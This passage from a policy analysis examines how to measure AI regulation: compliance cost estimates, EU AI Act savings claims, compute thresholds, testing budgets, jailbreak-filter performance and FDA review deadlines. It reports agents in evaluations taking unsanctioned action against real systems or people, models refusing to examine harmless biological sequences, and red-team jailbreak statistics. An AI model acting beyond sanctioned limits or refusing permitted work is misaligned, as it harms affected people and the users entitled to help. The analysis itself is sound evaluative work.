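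That year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, estimated the cost at €31 billion over five years, or €6.2 billion a year. This is between ten and thirty times the Commission's figure. Researchers who had worked on the study behind the Commission's estimate replied that the think tank had applied compliance costs to far too many AI systems and had wrongly assumed that firms were doing none of the required work already.

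This dispute is mostly about scope and what firms would have done without the Act, so better data on wages or hours would not have settled it. The Act adds little cost for a firm that already documents and tests its systems, but a lot for one that starts from nothing. Evaluators who publish an estimate should state how much of this work they assume firms would do without the law.

Four years later, the Commission still had no reliable calculation of what firms were paying, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It reused the 2021 figures as its baseline for estimating savings.

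### Asking chatbots to estimate the work

California's privacy regulators commissioned an official cost estimate for rules requiring businesses to assess the risks of how they process personal data, including in automated decisions. After talking to people in industry, the economists estimated that each business would spend 120 hours on this work in the first year. They valued that time at $56.40 an hour, the simple average of the wages of a clerk, a compliance officer and a lawyer, which in effect assumes that each does a third of the work.

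The cost is then $6,768 per business. The total is $89 million if the rules cover a quarter of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law, and $354 million if they cover all of them. Rinehart (2025) points out in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that many small firms would have to hire consultants, at perhaps $148 an hour. At that rate and the same number of hours, the total for all businesses would be about $930 million, more than ten times the lowest official figure.

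Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also tested the figures for compliance hours by asking three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the work under three sets of rules. One was a proposed federal rule requiring the largest AI developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

| Hours per firm | Official | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
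|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 1,140 and 380 | 280 |

The first-year figures don't fully support Rinehart's conclusion that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs and that officials may be systematically underestimating them. ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official 120 hours, and its estimate for federal reporting is below the official one. The figures for later years of the California rules support the conclusion better, because all three chatbots estimated much more work than the economists did.

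No firm had timed the work, so the chatbots' estimates couldn't be checked against measured hours. Two chatbots that give similar answers also aren't independent sources, because they probably learned from much of the same text, including trade associations' complaints about regulation. In the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts also differed widely from the real ones on some quantities. An evaluator could reasonably use the exercise to decide which official figures to check first. To find out whether a risk assessment takes 120 hours or 500, someone has to record the hours at a sample of firms of different sizes.

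Official estimates need checking. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 American estimates of paperwork. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Those errors went in opposite directions, so they don't show a general bias.

Rinehart puts the official cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, but the official figures he quotes add up to roughly a tenth of that. They are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which comes to about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion at his 2% discount rate.

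### Savings as a measure of success

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) announced that the wider package of digital rules containing this proposal could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The Commission also aims to cut administrative burdens by 25%, or 35% for small and medium-sized firms, so a saving counts as success under that target whether or not anyone measures harm.

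The €5 billion covers data, privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as AI. It consists of about €1.34 billion a year for three years, plus about €1.04 billion in one-off savings. The AI changes account for an estimated €297 million to €433 million a year, including a small saving for public authorities, or roughly €0.9 billion to €1.3 billion over three years.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year | Main assumption |
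|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to make sure their staff understand AI | €222.75m | €1,000 for each of 222,750 firms |
| Postpone the high-risk duties | €68m–€204m | Compliance costs 34% more without technical standards |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7m | 62 fewer public employees |
| Simplify documentation for mid-sized firms | €2.5m | €2,000 for each of 1,250 firms |
| End registration of exempted systems | €0.15m | €100 for each of 1,485 firms |

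More than half of the total comes from the duty to train staff, even at the top of the range. The Commission estimated that this duty costs firms "up to" €1,000 on average, beyond the training they would provide anyway, and then multiplied the full €1,000 by the number of firms that use AI.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still requires firms to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI and to register exempted systems, though with less information. If the softer versions of these duties save nothing, the estimated saving from the AI changes falls from between €297 million and €433 million a year to between €74 million and €210 million. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, so the original range is not a reliable estimate of what the law that passed will save.

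The 34% figure for the postponement comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. The European Commission received 44 responses, but companies could skip sections. On the cost of complying without standards, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. These percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered.

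Counting the first group at 80% and the others at the middle of their ranges gives the Commission's average only if the remaining 40% of companies, which gave no figure, are counted as expecting no increase.

(0.20 × 80%) + (0.1333 × 65%) + (0.2667 × 35%) + (0.40 × 0%) = 34%

Without the companies that gave no figure, the average is about 57% and the yearly saving is €113 million to €340 million, so the estimate that includes them may be too low. But the companies were volunteers with an interest in a delay, which could have pushed their answers up.

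The Commission also lists this saving as recurring, but it would last only until the standards arrive, because firms would then no longer face the extra cost. The column heading in the Commission's calculations refers to administrative costs, but this line includes substantive work such as testing and human oversight.

The Commission's calculation for mid-sized firms also contains an error. It starts with 38,000 firms and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that 10% of the developers have high-risk systems. These assumptions give about 520 firms, not the Commission's 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million.

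The €3.7 million is a saving in the regulators' own budgets. The Commission estimates that national authorities would have needed at least 117 people to supervise certain AI systems, and that the AI Office can do the work with 55. This is a real saving if the smaller team supervises the systems equally well. If it misses more violations, the public gets less protection, which the €3.7 million figure doesn't measure.

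### The harm during the delay

The Commission justified postponing the high-risk duties on the grounds that the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline and many governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without standards, developers would have to work out for themselves what the Act required, and some might have to pay an outside assessor instead of assessing themselves. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the same reasons. Members approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

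Consumer groups had warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the delay means a longer wait for important safeguards. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the Commission for presenting the wider package as technical when it proposes substantive changes, and for not properly assessing their effects.

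The critics are right about the Commission's assessment, which put no figure on the harm that might occur while the duties are on hold. Commission staff wrote that postponement could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly. They expected no change in safety because the requirements themselves stayed the same. That reasoning applies once the rules are in force, but it doesn't address what happens during the delay, which is 16 months for systems such as hiring tools and a year for AI in products such as toys.

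The European Commission's legislative proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), explains that officials did not prepare a full impact assessment because there were no policy options they could meaningfully compare. Yet the staff document does compare postponement with keeping the original date, describing the harm qualitatively and the cost in euros.

Even a rough calculation would have helped. By the Commission's figures, the high-risk duties would have cost firms €200 million to €600 million a year with standards, and 34% more without them, or €268 million to €804 million. If a one-year delay saved firms the full cost without standards, the savings would outweigh the harm only if the duties would have prevented less than that amount of harm, or about €0.60 to €1.80 per person in the EU.

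Officials could have debated whether the duties would have prevented that much discrimination, injury and wrongful refusal of benefits. The true break-even point is probably lower, because firms would only postpone some of the spending and had already started on some of it. But duties that nobody knew how to follow might have prevented little harm in their first year. The Commission may well have made the right decision, but an estimate of savings alone can't show that.

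### Regulatory budgets in the United States

The American government has gone further by limiting the cost of regulation. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, directs federal agencies to identify at least ten rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It also required the total added cost of new rules, minus the cost of repealed ones, to be significantly below zero in the 2025 fiscal year. For later years, the White House budget office sets a cost allowance for each agency. The order has no end date, but a later president can revoke it, as President Biden did in 2021 with a similar order from Trump's first term that required two repeals for each new rule.

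This is close to the cost budgeting that Crews recommends. It can push an agency to look for old rules that no longer help, which agencies otherwise have little reason to do. But it can also lead an agency to repeal useful rules.

Suppose an agency wants to issue an AI rule that would cost $100 million and avert $1 billion of harm. To make room for it, the agency repeals old rules that cost $120 million and avert $500 million of harm. Together, these changes count as a $20 million saving in the budget. The new rule has a net benefit of $900 million, but the repeals give up $380 million in net benefit. The order also covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't change the cost of state laws such as California's.

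### If AI does the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect compliance to become much cheaper. As AI agents improve at computer work, they should be able to do more of what safety rules require, such as attacking another model to find its weaknesses, running standard safety tests, monitoring for incidents, tracking changes in the law and writing reports.

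They propose an "automatability trigger", which would let some laws take effect only once this has happened. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this now takes human experts, whom a large developer can afford but a small one may not be able to. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test was available to every affected firm for no more than $10,000 per model. The test could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones.

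A trigger would cap the cost for every firm and give companies a reason to build the tool. Rules that apply only above a certain size of training run direct the cost to firms that can afford it, but they don't limit how high it goes.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that AI could become able to help make a pathogen before it can cheaply test for that ability. The law would then give the public no protection just when they needed it. Any other method could also set the start date too late, but this one gives the cost of compliance priority over the size of the risk.

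It would also be very hard to show that a test meets the 1% limit. By the rule of three, the government would need to try the test on about 300 models known to be dangerous, with no misses, to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1%. Far fewer than 300 such models exist, and producing more would be reckless. The Secretary would have to rely on judgement or on substitutes such as deliberately weakened models, and a company that disliked the law could challenge either in court.

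Even a test that met the limit could raise many false alarms. If ten models in 1,000 are dangerous, it would flag about ten dangerous models and about ten harmless ones. That may be acceptable if experts check the flagged models, but the cost estimate would have to include their time.

The companies best placed to build the tool may be the same developers the law would regulate. O'Keefe and Frazier hope that the prospect of sales will encourage them, but a developer that expects to lose more from the law than it would earn from the tool has a reason to build it slowly. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use an automated test for dangerous abilities to train a model to have those abilities.

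Some costs won't fall much. Guards at a data centre have to be there in person, and some tests need human judgement. If a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, software can't shorten the wait.

### A smaller bill for the same rules

If O'Keefe and Frazier are even partly right, compliance costs will become a poor guide to how strict a regime is. A firm's spending on tests is the number of tests times the price per test, and automation changes that price. In these invented cases, the first row is the starting point.

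| | Tests per model | Cost per test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, human testers | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Original rules, automated tests | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Looser rules, human testers | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Stricter rules, automated tests | 500 | $100 | $50,000 |

A government could report a 90% saving because each test became cheaper under the same rules, or because it dropped nine-tenths of the tests. In the last row, the rules require five times as many tests, yet firms pay half as much as before. An evaluator can separate changes in the rules from changes in the price of testing by applying the same cost per test to both sets of rules, as economists do when they adjust spending for inflation. At $1,000 a test, the stricter rules would cost $500,000 and the looser ones $10,000.

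The adjusted figure measures how much testing the rules require, but not whether anyone is safer. The automated tests might miss faults that a person would have found, or they might find more faults than a person would. If cheaper testing leads developers to release three times as many models, total harm could rise even though each model gets the same tests as before.

Cheaper tests also make developers more likely to test without a law. A developer that would never have spent $100,000 on testing might well spend $10,000 voluntarily, in which case the law would add almost nothing to its costs and avert very little harm.

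## Using compute as a measure of risk or of cost

Many laws and company reports measure the effort behind AI safety in computation rather than money. Legislators treat the compute used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it could be. Developers cite the compute they use for testing as evidence of care, and they present reductions in the compute used by safeguards as progress. Because a high figure suggests danger in training, diligence in testing and waste in safeguards, an evaluator could not tell from a single total for "compute" how well a regime is working.

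### The thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26

The compute thresholds in AI law are very large numbers of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need just over five weeks to reach 10^25 and a year to reach 10^26.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. The amended text of July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, keeps that threshold. California's threshold is 10^26, and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the definitions in the Illinois, New York and California laws as materially identical. Most of California's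 duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, a condition that, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, is meant to spare smaller companies.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from its planned size and the amount of data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's recitals expect developers to know in advance that they will exceed the compute threshold. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and by then someone may already have stolen the model.

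Compute is also hard to hide or fake. Heim and Koessler argue that a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design, and that a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods will get a weaker model. Compute thresholds also apply mainly to companies that can afford to comply. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation alone would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

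California wrote similar reasons into its law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires officials to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify.

Outsiders often have to rely on estimates of compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses published third-party figures to conclude that Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, are both below 10^26 operations. Such estimates are good enough for clear cases, but a regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud provider to classify a model near the threshold.

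### Filters and measures of risk

Supporters of these thresholds don't claim that compute measures risk. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for a closer look, and then to base safeguards on capability tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also warns against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

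The EU mostly follows this advice. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. If a model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use.

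An evaluator should therefore judge a threshold by how many dangerous models it misses and how many harmless ones it catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 200 models in a year, ten of which are dangerous. Thirty models exceed the threshold and are reviewed, including nine of the dangerous ones. The threshold misses one dangerous model and sends 21 harmless ones to review. A lower threshold might catch the tenth dangerous model but add 60 reviews.

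The number of models above the compute threshold is a poor measure of risk. Only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An evaluator who used this count to measure risk would report a more than sixfold increase between 2027 and 2030, however well the rules were working.

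### GPT-5 and the falling cost of capability

Until 2025, each new GPT model used far more training compute than the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. An evaluator who measured risk by training compute would therefore have rated the more capable model as less risky.

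OpenAI saved compute by relying less on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and more on the post-training that refines it. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, but new methods for training "reasoning" models made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods could match an older one given $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

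The case for a filter still stands, because both models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the EU's threshold would have covered them. But this weakens the argument that a developer can't reduce compute without making a weaker model. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to competition and a shortage of time, not regulation, but a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could also switch to more efficient methods.

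The evidence is more troubling for the higher threshold of 10^26. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25, and Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the next two and a half years, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times more than GPT-4. When California adopted the 10^26 threshold in September 2025, most of the leading models of the previous two years would therefore have fallen below it.

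Algorithms also improve, so reaching the same capability takes less compute each year. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take a ninth as many in two years.

10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until a capability that needed 10^26 needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
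| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

The tenfold row shows what would happen if a jump as large as the one from reasoning methods came every year, which seems unlikely. Even the threefold rate would quickly undermine a fixed threshold, especially since computation is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that operations per dollar on AI chips double every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $7 million training run to about $400,000 in two years. The threshold would then miss developers with far smaller budgets than the companies it was designed for.

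### Moving the line up or down

These figures seem to support a lower threshold, but most political pressure in Europe has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. That month, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to cross it within months.

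The disagreement comes partly from two different aims. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise as developers train bigger ones, while a threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the compute used to train frontier models would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 in two years, while matching the abilities of the original models might take only 1.1 × 10^24. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 100.

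California chose the first aim. Its legislature wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The argument for waiting is that new dangers will usually appear first in large models, so regulators will have time to study them before small developers catch up. That time may be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, through models that run on a personal computer.

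Regulators also have to decide which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. The EU and California also count later stages, which now looks like the better choice. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, though Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last much longer than a year.

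Even the broader definition is hard to apply in some cases. A large model may write the training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The AI Act's recital includes the compute used to generate synthetic data but doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generates it.

No training threshold counts the computation that happens when people use a model. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 2% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a success. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

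1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

The user has made the model much more dangerous by spending more on running it, but its training compute hasn't changed, so it is still on the same side of the threshold.

### What a testing budget buys

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. A developer who gives this model one attempt at the task will most likely report that the model can't do it, while one who gives it 100 attempts has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed. Testers can also give the model more time, better tools or extra training. Heim and Koessler cite research that such changes can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They recommend that testers make these changes, because people will use the improved model.

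In a 2025 illustration from Epoch AI, $2 million of post-training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. If so, testers who save money by skipping post-training could badly underestimate what the model will be able to do.

Companies that spend more on testing also find more faults in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get past a new set of filters, and found one high-risk vulnerability. At that rate, a company that paid for only 10,000 attempts would have had about a 5% chance of finding one.

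If regulators judged developers only by the number of vulnerabilities found, the company with the small budget would probably look better, even though its testing rules out less. At 95% confidence, no successes in 10,000 attempts rules out only success rates above 0.3 per thousand, by the rule of three. One success in 198,000 rules out rates above about 0.024 per thousand, less than a tenth of that limit. These limits are rough because they assume independent attempts, and real testers learn from each other. Developers should still report the number of attempts alongside the result. For capability tests, they should also show how the score changed as the budget grew, because a score that was still rising when testing stopped is only a lower bound.

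Compute can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models can recognise toxins among biological sequences. Some models refused to look at many of the sequences. The share of toxins caught differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers excluded these refusals or counted them as detections. Using more compute to test ten times as many sequences would make each figure more precise, but wouldn't settle whether a model that refuses has recognised a toxin.

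The amount of compute a developer uses for testing can also be a misleading sign of diligence. Running an irrelevant test a million times takes more compute than running a good test 1,000 times, and an inefficient test takes more than an efficient one.

Testing can cause harm. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If containment doesn't improve, doubling such runs could double the incidents. An evaluator who credits a developer for its tests should therefore also count the harm those tests cause.

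### Cheaper safeguards and the breach rate

Safeguards use compute every time someone sends a request, so developers have a strong reason to reduce the compute they use. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are separate AI filters that check conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. In the company's tests, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's restrictions, from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

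Switching the filters off would have saved all of that compute, but the success rate would have returned to 86%. An evaluator can therefore count saved compute as a gain without further calculation only if the breach rate stays the same or falls.

If the breach rate rises, the evaluator has to compare the saving with the extra harm. Suppose a model costs $1 billion a year to run and a cheaper filter reduces the added compute from 23.7% to 1%, saving the developer $227 million a year. If the cheaper filter also lets through ten more serious attacks a year, the harm exceeds the saving when the average attack does more than $22.7 million in damage. The developer would keep the saving, but other people would probably bear most of the harm.

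Anthropic's newer system reduces the added compute to about 1% by running a check that needs little compute on every exchange. The check reuses calculations that Claude has already made, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of traffic needed this second step in a one-month trial. The paper compares four systems, and the AI vendor OwnYourAI reproduces the full results.

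| System | Added compute (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The single classifier used 50% more compute than the last generation but had less than half the vulnerability rate, so a regulator that rewarded low compute would have discouraged a safety improvement. The two-stage system then cut the added compute by 81% with almost no change in the vulnerability rate, which is a gain by the test above. The final system reduced both added compute and the vulnerability rate again, but it refused more ordinary requests, about 500 per million instead of 360.

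The breach rates in the table are less certain than they look. The final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and its upper limit of 0.024 per thousand is above the last generation's rate of 0.0187. The new system is probably safer, but it could still be slightly worse. The figures also come from the developer, and they describe what hired testers found, not how often real attackers succeed.

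The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic says that the refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the first paper, describes it as not statistically significant. The last generation refused 0.073% of traffic, as the table above shows, and from that baseline the fall is about 32%.

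An average across all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for specialists. In the *BioFirewall* test, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the models differ and the task is unusual, but a biologist could face far more refusals than the average user. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to examine a harmless sequence, but it also cleared every toxin.

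## Counting reviews, audits and filings

An agency that reviews AI models will know how many it reviewed last year long before anyone knows how much harm it prevented. As Sparrow points out, the work produces these counts. They help in judging whether an agency can do its job at all. Although a high count can't show that a regime is succeeding, a low enough one can show that it is failing.

### Capacity, coverage and delay

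Suppose an agency receives 120 models a year and finishes reviewing 100. Its backlog grows by 20 a year, so after three years 60 models are waiting, and a developer that files then will wait about seven months for its review to start. A minister can conclude from this, without estimating harm, that the agency needs more staff or fewer models to review.

To calculate coverage, the evaluator also needs to know how many models there were to review. If 400 models were on the market, 100 reviews cover a quarter of them. Low coverage of the dangerous models is decisive evidence against a regime. An agency that reviews only three of ten dangerous models will miss at least seven, however good its tests are.

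Average delay can hide the cases that matter most. If nine reviews take two months each and the tenth takes 22, the average is only four months. The agency should publish its longest waits too. It should also say when it starts counting the delay, because it could shorten the official figure by refusing to register an application until the paperwork is perfect.

### Dangerous models that get through

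A review can prevent harm only if the agency looks at a dangerous model and recognises the danger.

Dangerous models missed = dangerous models present − dangerous models reviewed and detected

As another invented example, suppose developers release 100 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. The agency has enough staff to give all 100 a quick test or the 50 that look riskiest a thorough one.

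| | Quick test of all 100 | Thorough test of the riskiest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models reviewed | 10 | 8 |
| Share of those that the test detects | 40% | 90% |
| Dangerous models detected | 4 | 7.2 on average |
| Dangerous models missed | 6 | 2.8 on average |

The thorough plan completes half as many reviews as the quick plan but misses fewer than half as many dangerous models. A government that judged the agency on throughput would choose the quick plan.

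The thorough plan would detect slightly more dangerous models than the quick plan even if the agency chose its 50 models at random. Those 50 would include five dangerous models on average, and the test would detect 4.5 of them. The thorough plan would lose this advantage only if the agency chose worse than chance. With only four dangerous models among the 50, the test would detect 3.6 on average.

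Developers also have to act on the results. If they fix only half of the faults the thorough test finds, 6.4 dangerous models stay in use, which is worse than the quick plan with every fault fixed. An agency that publishes its number of reviews should therefore also publish how many models developers changed, restricted or withdrew because of them.

The number of dangerous models detected is hard to interpret by itself. Four detections could mean that there were ten dangerous models and reviewers found 40% of them, or that there were four and reviewers found them all. To tell these apart, the agency could slip models with known faults into its reviewers' workload. If the reviewers caught eight of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but even this rough estimate would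 be more informative than the number of reviews.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best evidence on how speed targets affect the quality of safety reviews comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs. Until 1992 it had no time limit. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let it charge companies for reviews in return for meeting deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that the FDA had 12 months, later ten, to review a standard drug and six months to review a "priority" drug. It had to meet the deadline for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months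 in 2001.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were less safe than drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of the others.

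Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, called the deadlines "guidelines" and denied that they affected drug safety. The agency also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records were also missing many, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures cover approvals from 1993 to 2005.

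| | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original share with severe problems | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected share with severe problems | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | 3 |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few drugs, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.4 to 6.5, and a few missed warnings can change the result noticeably. The difference between the groups remained after the corrections, but its size is very uncertain.

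In a larger follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues analysed 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals were unusually rare in the sixth month, so the deadline probably caused the surge.

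The team then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that hurried reviewers might neglect the last stages of their work, such as settling the label and telling doctors about risks.

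A difficult application might take longer to review and also concern a riskier drug, even if nobody rushed. The adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove it, because two drugs for the same disease may differ in ways that the data don't record. In their comment *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that the follow-up left out obvious confounding factors and still contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had an interest in the answer. But Cohen, Gurun and Li, who had no such stake, also cite the comment in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) as evidence that the original findings aren't robust.

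Both of Carpenter's studies also measure harm indirectly. The FDA decides when to issue a warning, and it has more chances to notice a problem with a popular drug. The studies leave out rejected drugs, so they can't show whether deadlines led the FDA to reject good ones.

### The December surge

A count can apparently distort reviews even when nobody has set a target for it. Cohen and colleagues found that, across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.64% of drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Official deadlines can't explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application. The FDA's reporting year can't explain the December peak either, because it ends in September.

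Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, after adjustments for the disease and other factors. The December surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before then. The team thinks the most likely explanation is that regulators try to finish pending work before a break, and that people judge them informally on how many drugs they approve. People can see an approval immediately but may not see the drug's side effects for years.

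The team estimated the death toll at 1,400 to 9,000 a year and called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. The estimate relied on reports of side effects, which are incomplete and more numerous for popular drugs. The team also couldn't measure how many patients the drugs helped, so it called the overall effect on welfare unclear.

### What faster drug reviews were worth

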